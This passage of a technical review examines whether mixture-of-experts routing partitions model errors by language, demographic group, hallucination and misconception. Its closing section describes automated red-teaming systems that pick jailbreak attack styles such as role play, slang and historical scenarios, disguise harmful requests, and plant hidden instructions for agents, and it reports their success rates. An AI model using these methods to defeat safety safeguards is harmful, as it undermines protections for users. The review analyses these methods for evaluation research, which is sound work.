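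Only the Arabic experts passed the strict version of this test. Disabling them raised the model's perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia from 8.2 to 49. Measured as an increase in loss, the largest side effect, on English, was about a quarter as large. Disabling the Spanish experts also seriously damaged performance on Spanish, but the side effect on Arabic was at the limit. For mathematics, the result depended on how the researchers measured the damage. For four of the five sets that failed, disabling the experts still damaged performance on their own kind of text more than disabling random experts did. So even when a router separates a group from other inputs and the chosen experts affect that group, an auditor may not be able to change only that group's results.

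### Languages that use different experts

The link between routing and group performance is clearer for languages. The MGSM benchmark contains the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, so differences in subject matter cannot explain gaps in accuracy between languages. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that Qwen3 solved 95.2% of the problems in English and 48.4% in Swahili.

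Researchers gave four models translations of the same passages and compared the routing for each language with the routing for English. The differences were usually large in the first and last layers and smaller in the middle. Models did better at reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Training data could explain this, since a model trained on more text in a language may both route it more like English and perform better in it.

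Bandarkar and colleagues therefore intervened on the experts that the router used much more often for English mathematics problems than for general text. While the model worked in other languages, they raised these experts' scores in the middle layers or forced the router to choose them. Average accuracy outside English rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points in three models. A similar intervention for medical questions added 0.7 to 1.0 points. English accuracy on the mathematics problems fell slightly, so the gains don't come from a general improvement in mathematics.

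Accuracy improved on average, but the gains were small compared with the gaps between languages. Qwen3's accuracy in Swahili rose from 48.4% to 51.6%, still 43 points below English. Results for single languages are noisy, and the same model's accuracy in Thai fell by 4.4 points. The researchers tuned the intervention separately for each model, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. Intervening outside the middle layers made performance worse.

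Disabling a language's experts has much larger effects. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) disabled the experts that Qwen3's router used mainly for one language. Disabling a language's experts in the early layers cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.8% to 6.8% for Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% for Bengali, but German accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Disabling one language's experts lowered accuracy in the other languages by an average of 1.2 points. In the late layers, disabling the French experts left accuracy on French problems about the same, but the share of answers written in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%.

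Removing Swahili's early experts makes the model even weaker in Swahili, which shows that its performance depends on those experts but not that they cause the original weakness. Chen and colleagues found better evidence about the cause when they also steered middle-layer routing toward experts associated with English, which improved accuracy by 7.2 points in Swahili and 1.9 points on average over six languages.

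Scarce training data may also cause unusual routing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports uneven routing in the deep layers for Hebrew, and finds that fine-tuning on Hebrew narrows the gap. In *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used routing to choose which experts to train. Training 16 experts of Phi-3.5-MoE chosen this way on Bengali raised the model's F1 score on Bengali questions from 36.0 to 46.9. Training 16 random experts raised it to 41.9, and training the 16 most active ones raised it to 49.5. Choosing experts at random therefore produced more than half of the gain, and the simpler method of choosing the most active ones worked better than theirs.

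### Image classifiers with group labels

The largest reported reductions in demographic gaps come from small image classifiers. Hwang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, argues that imbalanced training data lead a router to concentrate each subgroup on a few experts. The study uses the CelebA celebrity photographs and a classifier with four experts, all of which contribute to every prediction with weights set by the router.

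The evidence for this concentration is a chart of the average weights, which differ visibly between subgroups in an ordinary mixture. To correct it, Hwang's method, FAMoE, changes training in two ways. It gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its subgroup, so an image from a subgroup of 1,000 counts 20 times as much as one from a subgroup of 20,000. It also rewards the router for spreading its weights over the experts:

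$$L = L_{\text{weighted}} - \lambda H(g), \qquad H(g) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i \log g_i$$

The entropy *H* is highest when all four experts have equal weights. The table shows the average accuracy gap, in percentage points, between demographic groups with the same correct label.

| Predicted attribute | Groups compared | Ordinary network | Mixture | FAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Men and women | 27.8 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
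| Attractiveness | Young and old | 16.8 | 22.4 | 8.3 |
| Big nose | Men and women | 17.6 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| Big nose | Young and old | 14.7 | 14.1 | 3.3 |

FAMoE reduced the gap in every case but lowered overall accuracy by 1.0 to 4.0 points compared with the ordinary mixture. The routing correction, an entropy term, contributed little. For attractiveness and gender, weighting the images reduced the gap from 13.3 to 4.2 points, and adding the entropy term reduced it only to 4.1. Hwang doesn't report the effect of the entropy term alone.

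The results also don't establish that skewed routing caused the gaps. The mixture had a smaller gap than the ordinary network in three of the four comparisons. The entropy term pushes the router toward equal weights for every image, so it would make the chart look more balanced even if the errors stayed the same.

An earlier study changed the classifier's output directly. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an efficient way to run many experts at once, which the researchers used to build a CelebA classifier with 128 experts in its final layer. Like other classifiers, it did badly on blond men when predicting hair colour and on old women when predicting age. They averaged the expert weights over training images of the group to get a profile *ā*, then added a correction to the classifier's score *y* for the attribute:

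$$y' = y + \lambda\, \bar{a}^{\top} a$$

Here *a* contains the expert weights for the current image. The researchers set the size of *λ* to 128 and chose its sign according to the error they wanted to correct. If the profile and the image both use the same 16 experts equally, the correction has a size of 8. An image that uses none of the profile's experts gets no correction.

| | Accuracy on blond men | Overall accuracy, hair | Accuracy on old women | Overall accuracy, age |
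|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 40.9% | 95.9% | 55.5% | 89.0% |
| Oversampling during training | 65.5% | 95.8% | 66.9% | 89.0% |
| One changed threshold for everyone | 84.3% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Expert correction | 84.7% | 94.9% | 86.6% | 84.7% |

Changing the threshold alone helped the target groups nearly as much, but it lowered overall accuracy more. The experts helped by limiting the correction to images that resembled the group. This works even if the experts did not cause the errors, because the routing only has to detect the group. The correction can still cause new errors, for instance when an image of a man with brown hair is routed to the same experts as images of blond men.

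Both methods need labels for the groups. In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) tried to remove several unknown biases without such labels. They used handwritten digits with seven misleading cues, including colour, position and background texture. A simple classifier predicted texture best from the first of the network's four blocks and position best from the last. They therefore put one expert after each block and trained a gate to combine the experts' predictions.

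This raised accuracy to 70.4%, compared with 52.1% when all the experts were after the last block. With the experts at all four depths but none of the method's other techniques, accuracy was still 67.5%, so most of the gain came from the experts' placement. For chest X-rays with only one misleading cue, placement alone made almost no difference.

On CelebA, Li and colleagues predicted whether people wore lipstick and measured worst-group accuracy for each of four possible biases. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.0%, a much smaller gain than on the digits. Their partition divides features by depth, and every image passes through all four experts, so it doesn't give an auditor separate groups of images. They also didn't test whether each expert handles a distinct bias.

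### Why the results differ

Model size alone cannot explain why routing changes had so little effect on stereotypes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, FARE changed stereotype preference by 0.8 points, while disabling early experts lowered accuracy in Swahili by 48 points. The position of the experts may matter more. In the 2024 CelebA classifier, the experts form the final layer, so a correction directly changes the answer. In a language model, each MoE layer adds its output to a representation that also bypasses the layer, and later layers can compensate for a change.

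The studies also used group labels differently. FARE used demographic words to find experts that respond to a group, and measured bias only when choosing the layers and strength. Hwang's labels gave the group and correct answer for each training image, so training could put more weight on the combinations the classifier was likely to get wrong. The 2024 correction likewise started from a group with a known error. Partition-and-Debias, which had no bias labels, gained only a little on CelebA, though it also differed in the attribute it predicted.

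The studies also differ in whether the researchers changed the experts or only the choice among them. As in small mixtures, rerouting can't correct an error that every expert makes, such as a stereotype they all learned from the training text, or an error that comes from other parts of the network. Rerouting may work better for languages, because some experts seem to provide abilities that others lack. Retraining, as in FAMoE, can change what every expert has learned.

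None of these studies compares rerouting with retraining on the same model and bias. One could retrain the experts that FARE identified in OLMoE and measure stereotype preference on sentence pairs not used to select them. As a control, the comparison would need an equal number of randomly chosen experts trained on the same text, since random experts produced more than half of the improvement in Bengali.

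## Whether routing sorts factual errors and misconceptions

An auditor might use a model's routing to predict whether an answer is wrong or to identify the kind of error it contains. Success at the first task does not imply success at the second. In the earlier example of 100 errors, a detector that scores every error 1 and every correct answer 0 would have an AUROC of 1, but its scores would not separate the misread dates from the dropped carries. An auditor needs that separation to repair a misconception, but almost all the evidence from MoE models is about predicting whether an answer is wrong.

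### Six signals from the router and the experts

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) presents InnerExpert, a detector of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. One of its signals is router entropy, the measure of evenness that FAMoE rewarded during training. With four experts, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24 bits. The probabilities in the first router example (0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03) give 1.37 bits, and equal probabilities give the maximum of 2 bits. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of image models, treats high entropy as a sign of indecisive routing, which might mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

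The other five signals describe what the selected experts produce and how expert use accumulates over an answer. The table gives the AUROC of each signal alone for whole answers, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Routing signal | What it measures | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | How evenly the router spreads its probabilities for a token | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity | How closely the outputs of the selected experts agree | 0.397 | 0.717 |
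| Expert hidden score | How varied each selected expert's outputs have been so far | 0.693 | 0.722 |
| Expert usage | How the routing weight so far divides among the experts | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Gini impurity | The chance that two random draws from that usage give different experts | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Inverse Herfindahl index | The effective number of experts in use | 0.685 | 0.784 |

No signal was strong in both models. In Gemma 4, answers with high router entropy were more often correct, the opposite of the expected pattern. The last two signals are nearly the same measurement, because both depend only on the sum of squared usage shares.

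InnerExpert combines the six signals with two ordinary ones, computed from the model's hidden states and its attention. A small classifier turns them into a score for each token, and the highest token score becomes the answer's score. To get training data, Fonseca and colleagues had each model answer news questions twice, with and without a passage of evidence in the prompt. Another language model, GLM-5.1, then marked the unsupported words. The best versions of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on answers from Gemma 4 and 0.88 on those from OLMoE. For single tokens, the best results were 0.75 and 0.76.

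### How much of the result comes from routing

The study does not settle how much the routing signals contribute. It reports results for each signal separately, but not for the same classifier trained on the ordinary signals alone. The closest comparison is with HaluNet, a detector that uses output probabilities and hidden states but no routing. HaluNet scored 0.901 on Gemma 4 and 0.851 on OLMoE, against 0.912 and 0.882 for InnerExpert. These gaps are small and could partly reflect the detectors' different classifiers.

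A second difficulty is that the labels closely follow whether the prompt contained evidence. In the training data, GLM-5.1 marked 85.4% of Gemma 4's answers as hallucinated when the prompt contained no evidence and 13.3% when it contained some. On this data, a detector that used only the presence of evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86. For OLMoE, the rates were 99.7% and 66.2%, and the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.80. The test sets also mix the two conditions, so much of InnerExpert's score may come from recognising prompts with evidence.

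Answer length could have a similar effect. Gemma 4 often replied in two or three words when given evidence, but tended to reply in full sentences without it. The usage signals accumulate over the answer, starting with only the experts that processed the first token and spreading over more experts as the answer continues. These signals' high scores in Gemma 4 may therefore partly reflect longer answers. Training and testing a detector only on answers without evidence would remove the first problem and reduce the second.

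### Transplanting router scores

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested whether routing also affects how a model judges errors, in addition to reflecting them. It used 290 pairs of step-by-step solutions, each with one correct solution and one that makes its first error at a particular step. Nine MoE models read a solution up to that step and judged whether the step was correct.

A linear classifier trained on the router's scores at the end of each step distinguished correct steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 across the eight models with recorded scores. A classifier that used only the words of the step reached 0.74. However, the router-based classifier learned from labeled steps and used the scores of all the experts. With only the selected experts' weights, which are closer to the partition an auditor would see, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.79.

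The researchers then recorded router scores while a model read one solution, the donor, and inserted them while it read another, the receiver. The receiver's text stayed the same. They measured the judgment by a margin *M*, the log probability of the verdict "incorrect" minus that of "correct", each averaged over its tokens. If *C* and *E* are the correct and erroneous solutions in a pair, and an arrow points from donor to receiver, the average shift toward the donor's label is

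$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(M_{E \to C} - M_C\big) - \big(M_{C \to E} - M_E\big)\Big]$$

A positive *T* does not prove that the transplant carried any information about correctness. Suppose the margin is −1 for the correct solution and +1 for the erroneous one, and any transplant simply confuses the model, moving both margins to 0. Each solution has then moved one unit toward the other's label, so *T* is 1. Du and colleagues therefore added a second measure. They kept one receiver *r* and gave it scores from an erroneous donor and then from a correct donor, both taken from a different problem:

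$$D = M_{E' \to r} - M_{C' \to r}$$

In the example, both transplants bring the margin to 0, so *D* is 0. *D* is positive only if the erroneous donor pushes the model further toward "incorrect" than the correct donor does.

Replacing the router scores in every layer gave a positive *T* in all nine models. These replacements reversed 6% to 23% of verdicts, while random changes of the same size reversed 3% to 11%. But *D* was clearly above zero only in gpt-oss-20b, where it was 0.07. In six models, the upper end of the 95% interval for *D* was less than 15% of *T*. When the researchers replaced the scores in a single layer, *D* was indistinguishable from zero in every model.

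An insensitive test would also have produced values near zero. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the comparison with the post-MoE residual state, the token's representation after the layer has added the experts' output. *D* was positive for both correct and erroneous receivers in eight of the nine models, although the transplant covered only one layer and one token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, *D* was 0.73 for correct receivers and 0.59 for erroneous ones, compared with −0.01 for router scores. Transplanting only the experts' combined output gave a positive *D* in five models.

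The control shows that the test can detect a transfer of correctness, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between the router and the residual state. The residual state contains the results of attention and all earlier layers, so replacing it changes far more of the computation. Correct and erroneous donors also differ in wording, which could account for about two thirds of the effect in OLMoE. Still, the router result resembles FARE's failure to reduce stereotypes. In both cases, routing responds to a property of the text without controlling the corresponding output.

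### When the router picks poor experts

Routing could still cause errors if the router fails to select experts that would have done better. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, looked for such cases in models' correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the set of experts the router selected with 32 alternative sets of the same size, sampled from the 32 experts with the highest scores. They counted a set as better if it gave the actual next token a higher probability.

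They sorted the tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave to the next token. The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Average probability | Share of tokens | Router's choice was best | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
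| Up to 50% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On the last group, called fragile tokens, the router almost never made the best choice, and the best alternative raised the probability by 20.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 12 to 25 points.

These gaps overstate what a better router could achieve. The researchers identified the best of 33 choices using the next token, so some choices ranked first by chance. A random pick would be best 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, the router's choice was in the top ten 36.7% of the time, so it was usually middling rather than bad. A fragile token may also be one of several acceptable continuations, in which case giving it a low probability isn't a mistake.

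Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. In the small mixtures of 1991, every expert processed every example, so the gate could learn which did better. A modern layer runs only the selected experts, so its training loss contains no information about what the others would have produced. Load balancing doesn't supply that information, because it depends only on how much the router uses each expert.

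To see whether they could recover some of the loss, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router to favor the better alternatives. Both models they tested became slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts. But the gap on fragile tokens did not shrink, going from 19.2 to 21.9 points on the same text.

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, changed the routing to correct factual errors. They removed experts one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on hard-to-predict tokens. They then raised each expert's routing probability in proportion to that increase, by up to 0.1, and moved some of the experts' slots to layers that mattered more for these tokens. The total number of active experts stayed about the same.

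Scores on three factual benchmarks rose by an average of 3.1 points across three models. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b each gained 1.9 points, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained 5.5. Two of DeepSeek's scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 11.7 and 16.8 points, while its other four scores rose by an average of 1.0 point.

The method adds the same bonus to an expert for every question, so it does not choose a different correction for each misconception. In a layer of 128 experts, where the average routing probability is below 0.01, a bonus near 0.1 could bring an expert into use for most tokens. The main results cover whole benchmarks, so they do not show whether some misconceptions responded more than others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rerouting cannot supply a fact that no expert has learned.

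### Errors that a model repeats consistently

A misconception should be especially hard to detect from signs of uncertainty, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) offers some evidence from models without experts. The researchers asked each trivia question 30 times and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. The groups included questions that got more than ten different answers and questions that got the same wrong answer at least half the time.

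They then trained classifiers to predict the pattern from the model's internal representation of a single answer. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers and 0.81 to 0.88 for questions the model usually got right. It was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions the model consistently got wrong, the lowest result in each of the four models.

Consistency describes how often an error recurs. Two consistent errors may have unrelated causes, so being consistently wrong is still not a failure type in the sense used for the date and carry errors. Another result in the paper suggests that errors do differ internally. A detector trained on one task seldom outperformed the model's output probabilities on another, except when the tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

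InnerExpert's AUROC for Gemma 4 was highest on TruthfulQA, at 0.974, but this score may mostly reflect whether the model was repeating a supplied answer or relying on its memory. The paper's counts show that half of these answers came from prompts with evidence, and for this dataset the evidence appears to have been the reference answer itself. The score therefore may not contradict the idea that misconceptions are hard to detect, and Fonseca and colleagues themselves note that detectors of this kind assign low uncertainty to false statements learned faithfully from the training data.

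### Separate directions for separate misconceptions

The most suggestive evidence that misconceptions have distinct internal signatures comes from older models without routers. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which fall into 38 categories such as conspiracies and logical falsehoods. For each question, they averaged the model's activations over several truthful answers and subtracted the average over several false ones. This gave each question its own direction in activation space, pointing from falsehood toward truth.

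In a two-dimensional plot of these directions for six categories, questions from the same category tended to lie close together. The two categories about confusing one thing with another were near each other, while logical falsehoods formed a different pattern. The researchers then grouped all the directions with k-means, without using the category labels, and trained a separate truthfulness classifier for each cluster. The method pushes the model's activations along these classifiers' directions as the model writes an answer.

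Using several directions raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 23.1 to 40.4, while a single direction raised it only to 27.6. Adjusting the strength of each push to the current activations brought the score to 42.3. The full method changed the model's output probabilities about as much as the single direction did, so a stronger push does not explain the gain. On multiple-choice questions, several directions beat a single one by only 0.9 points on one measure and 2.7 on another.

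These results do not establish that the clusters correspond to misconceptions. The plot covers six of the 38 categories, and the paper's main results include no measure of agreement between clusters and categories. The method also applies the directions from all the clusters together, without assigning a new question to any one of them, so the gain could come from covering more of activation space rather than from matching a correction to a type of error. The comparison of components does not include a random division of the questions into the same number of groups, which would help distinguish these explanations.

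A TruthfulQA category can also contain many separate false beliefs. Two conspiracy theories may share a category and a style of answer without a common cause.

### Misconceptions as latent classes

Verma (2025), in *EDGE*, gives a formal definition of what such a partition should recover. The framework is for human students, and it treats a misconception as a latent class, a hidden category that has to be inferred from wrong answers. Each wrong answer becomes a list of numbers *x* that describes the question, the wrong option chosen, the response time and the student's confidence. The model then assumes that

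$$p(x \mid \text{wrong}) = \sum_m \pi_m\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Here *π* is the share of a student's errors that come from misconception *m*, and each misconception produces a bell-shaped cloud of errors with centre *μ* and spread *Σ*. Unlike InnerExpert, this model only sorts answers already known to be wrong.

Verma's formula for estimating the shares does not quite match this model. It multiplies the likelihoods of all of a student's errors under each misconception, as if one misconception had caused every error. Suppose a student makes four date errors and two carry errors, and each error is nine times as likely under its own misconception as under the other. With equal starting probabilities, the formula gives the date misconception a share of 98.8%. Fitting the mixture above to the same errors gives it about 71%, which leaves about 29% for the carry misconception.

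The paper contains no experiments and leaves testing on students to future work. If the idea were applied to a language model, the clusters could reflect subject matter instead of misconceptions, because *x* includes a description of the question.

The framework does suggest a way to check a cluster. After identifying a misconception, it generates a new question that differs as little as possible from the original but on which the faulty shortcut fails. If a cluster corresponds to misreading dates, changing 3 April to 3 March should remove the error, because 3/3 reads the same whether the day or the month comes first.

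### How to test a router for misconception types

None of these studies shows a router separating types of misconception without labels. The studies of routers predict errors or change overall accuracy. Of the two that address types of misconception, one uses models without routers and the other has no data.

An experiment could start with questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. Every misconception should appear in several subjects, and every subject should include several misconceptions. For example, date errors and arithmetic carrying errors would both occur in history questions and in contract questions. Otherwise, a router that sorts only by subject would seem to have found the misconceptions. The questions could come from an existing test, or from clusters of errors found by automated search if people then identify the causes.

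The researchers would record the routing over each question and answer, keep only the wrong answers, and cluster them without the misconception labels. They would then assign fresh errors to the clusters and compare the assignments with the labels. As baselines, they would also cluster the errors by text alone and by residual state. Finally, they would check whether correct answers to similar questions fall into the same clusters as the errors. If they do, the routing probably reflects the type of question.

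A good match would not show whether the routing causes the errors. To test that, researchers could adapt the comparison in RouteVerify by using two wrong donors instead of one wrong and one correct. The receiver would be a question on which each misconception leads to a different wrong answer, such as how many days lie between two dates. If routing carries the type of error, scores from a date error should favour the answer that comes from misreading the date, and scores from a carry error should favour the other. Transplanting the residual state would again show whether the test can detect such a difference.

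## Partitions in red-teaming

A partition can help a red team even when nobody knows what causes the errors in each part. Red teams usually test a model before release and have limited time. Dividing possible failures into categories lets them record which kinds they have tested for (coverage), decide where to search next (allocation) and report the model's weaknesses (diagnosis).

These uses can conflict, because a search that concentrates on known weaknesses leaves few tests for everything else. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. Their system combines harmful requests and disguises that people have collected, and learns from each attempt which combinations to try next. In 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 876 times, a cautious version of the learned search 1,552 times and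 an aggressive version 4,500 times. But the aggressive version's successes came from fewer different requests than the cautious version's (1,052 against 1,321), and its requests were more alike.

Red-teaming systems also differ in where their categories come from. People can define the categories and let an algorithm choose among them, or an algorithm can form them from the failures it finds.

### Searching within a published taxonomy

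*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a published taxonomy with 314 detailed risk categories. A language model takes the name of a category, works out situations in which the harm might occur, and writes test cases. Another component chooses attack methods for each test, using a memory of which methods and combinations have worked before. A separate agent reads research papers and adds new attack methods. The system therefore learns how to attack but keeps the risk categories that people defined.

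On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 90% of AutoRedTeamer's tests succeeded, compared with 21% of human-written tests for the same categories. AutoRedTeamer rewrites or replaces tests that don't work, so its success rate shows how far a persistent search can get, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. If the search eventually succeeds almost everywhere, the success rates also no longer show where the model is weakest.

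With so many categories, some will look weak by chance, as some of the 50 random parts did in the earlier calculation. If a model had a 20% chance of failing each test and each category had ten tests, it would fail at least half the tests in about ten of the 314 categories.

*AutoPI* (2026), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, measures coverage as the share of categories with at least one successful attack. It recommends reporting this share alongside the overall success rate, since developers train their defences on the attacks a red team finds. In an experiment it cites, the training attacks clustered on two templates, and after training, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

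Such a figure depends on how finely the list divides attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) checked existing benchmarks against a taxonomy of attacks and found that they covered 6 of its 24 broad cells. But sixty of the taxonomy's narrowest categories each contained at least ten distinct techniques, so one success in such a category would count as coverage even if nobody had tried the others.

A category with no successful attacks is ambiguous too. The model may resist those attacks, or the team may not have tried enough of them. If a fault appears in 2% of attempts, 50 attempts would miss it 36% of the time.

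### Letting a bandit choose among named styles

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) also started from a list, but they learned which entries work on a particular model. The list contains ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and historical scenarios. For each style, they trained one expert, a small set of extra weights added to the same language model. They rewarded each expert for writing prompts that a safety classifier labeled unsafe, and did not use the model under test in this training.

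At test time, a bandit algorithm selects an expert for each attempt. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler with several machines has to find the one that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Here each style is a machine, and it pays 1 if the target's response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. After each attempt *x*, the algorithm updates the average payoff *m* of the style it used, where *n* is the number of attempts with that style so far:

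$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{x - m}{n}$$

The researchers tried two rules for choosing the next style. The epsilon-greedy rule picks the style with the highest average 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the style with the highest value of

$$m + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where *t* is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for styles the algorithm has rarely tried. After 100 attempts, a style with 30 successes in 60 tries has a value of 0.89, and one with 3 successes in 10 tries has a value of 1.26. UCB therefore tries the second style next, although its average is lower. If that attempt fails, the style's value drops to 1.19.

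Ziakas and colleagues compare this to routing in a mixture of experts (MoE), with the router added after training. This router favours the experts that make another model fail, which reverses the usual incentive. Some experts in MoE language models matter more than others for refusals, but Red-Bandit treats the target as a black box and does not use its internal routing.

The researchers present the bandit's final preferences as a diagnosis of each model's weaknesses, but the two rules often gave different diagnoses. The table shows the style each rule used most and that style's share of the attempts.

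| Target model | Favourite under UCB | Favourite under epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypotheticals (17.2%) | Hypotheticals (75.7%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Historical scenarios (34.7%) | Uncommon dialects (71.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Historical scenarios (22.7%) | Uncommon dialects (45.6%) |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios (23.7%) | Slang (45.8%) |

The rules agreed on only one model of the four. For GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy used UCB's favourite in just 5.7% of attempts.

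These shares show how often the algorithm chose a style, not how often the style worked. Epsilon-greedy can settle on a style that succeeded early and then rarely test the others. The test set had 104 harmful instructions with up to ten attempts each, so a style with a share of 1% got at most about ten attempts. Several styles may also work about equally well. An attacker could then reasonably choose either favourite, but neither would identify a special weakness.

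Giving every style the same number of attempts and reporting each style's success rate would be better for diagnosis. Dividing 1,040 attempts equally would give 104 per style, and the difference between two success rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even this small experiment could detect large differences. Equal testing would find fewer successful attacks than the bandit does, so a team that wants both a diagnosis and many successful attacks would need to reserve some of its attempts for equal testing.

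The bandit improved the attacks only modestly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained experts succeeded on the first attempt 55.8% of the time when styles were chosen at random and 58.7% when the bandit chose them, a difference of three instructions out of 104. With untrained experts, the bandit raised the rate more, from 38.5% to 50.9%.

The bandit can also favor a style because its expert is better trained and so succeeds more often, whatever the target's weaknesses. It can only identify styles that someone listed. If a model's real weakness were long prompts, and the role-play expert happened to write the longest ones, the bandit's choices would wrongly suggest a weakness to role play.

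### Forming categories from the failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from the errors it finds. The system searches for questions that a language model answers wrongly, mostly ordinary ones about knowledge, reasoning and programming. Learning to Split and AGRO also formed groups from errors, but they divided an existing dataset, whereas ProbeLLM writes new questions as it searches.

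The search starts from benchmark questions and builds two trees, in which each new question is derived from an earlier one. The broad search, which the paper calls Macro, clusters the questions tried so far, picks a representative of each cluster, and asks a language model for a question on a different topic. The narrow search, Micro, keeps the topic and changes details such as names or quantities. The model that writes the questions can run code and search the web to check the correct answer.

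ProbeLLM uses a rule much like Red-Bandit's UCB to decide which search to use and which question to extend. The rule adds the failure rate of a question's descendants to a bonus for questions that ProbeLLM has rarely extended. The broad search provides coverage, and the narrow search tests whether an error recurs.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures by error as well as topic. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and the system embeds this description together with the question. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and leaves out isolated points as noise. A language model then describes each cluster based on typical failures, failures near the cluster's edge, and similar questions that the target answered correctly. The correct answers help show where the weakness ends, a check that many of the earlier slice descriptions lacked.

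Five annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that people could see what the failures in a cluster had in common, but that could be just a shared topic. For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN also classed 32% to 51% of the failures as noise and left them out of the clusters.

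Cluster membership also depended somewhat on the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues varied these settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one of them. On average, such a pair shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target model.

### More errors or more kinds of error

Across 12 target models, those with higher error rates tended to have more clusters (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues conclude that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways, and that the cluster count reflects this diversity rather than an artefact of the method.

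But each model took 100 tests on each of five benchmarks, so weaker models had more failures to cluster. The table shows failure counts estimated from the published error rates for the four models whose cluster sizes the paper also gives.

| Target model | Failures in 500 tests | Clusters | Average cluster size | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
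| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many failures as DeepSeek, but the two models had the same number of clusters per 100 failures, and their clusters were roughly the same size. We would expect this if more failures simply produced more clusters.

A search that finds more failures need not find a wider variety of them. In the experiment by Zymet and colleagues, the aggressive search had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one but drew on fewer different requests.

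Still, the number of failures does not fully explain ProbeLLM's cluster counts. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini had a 63% error rate and 10 clusters, while a newer 8-billion-parameter Ministral model had a 57% error rate and 16 clusters. Either the Ministral model's failures were more varied, or the counts are too noisy to compare.

An equal-sample control would settle much of this. It would draw the same number of failures from each model, cluster them with the same settings, and repeat the process many times. Draws of 180 failures would be small enough to include all 12 models. If the weaker models still produced more clusters, their failures would be more varied by this measure. If the cluster counts evened out, the original correlation would have come from the number of failures. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers when comparing ProbeLLM's failures with those from existing benchmarks,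 but not when comparing models.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) call for a similar test in *The Architecture of Errors*. They propose that within one application, the number of named failure types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures examined, and they note that checking this requires counting types in subsamples of different sizes. At the rate they use for planning, doubling the failures would add only about 1.3 types. DeepSeek and Llama differ by nine clusters, which is much more and may mean that several of ProbeLLM's clusters belong to one type. This is weak evidence because the two models may differ in other ways.

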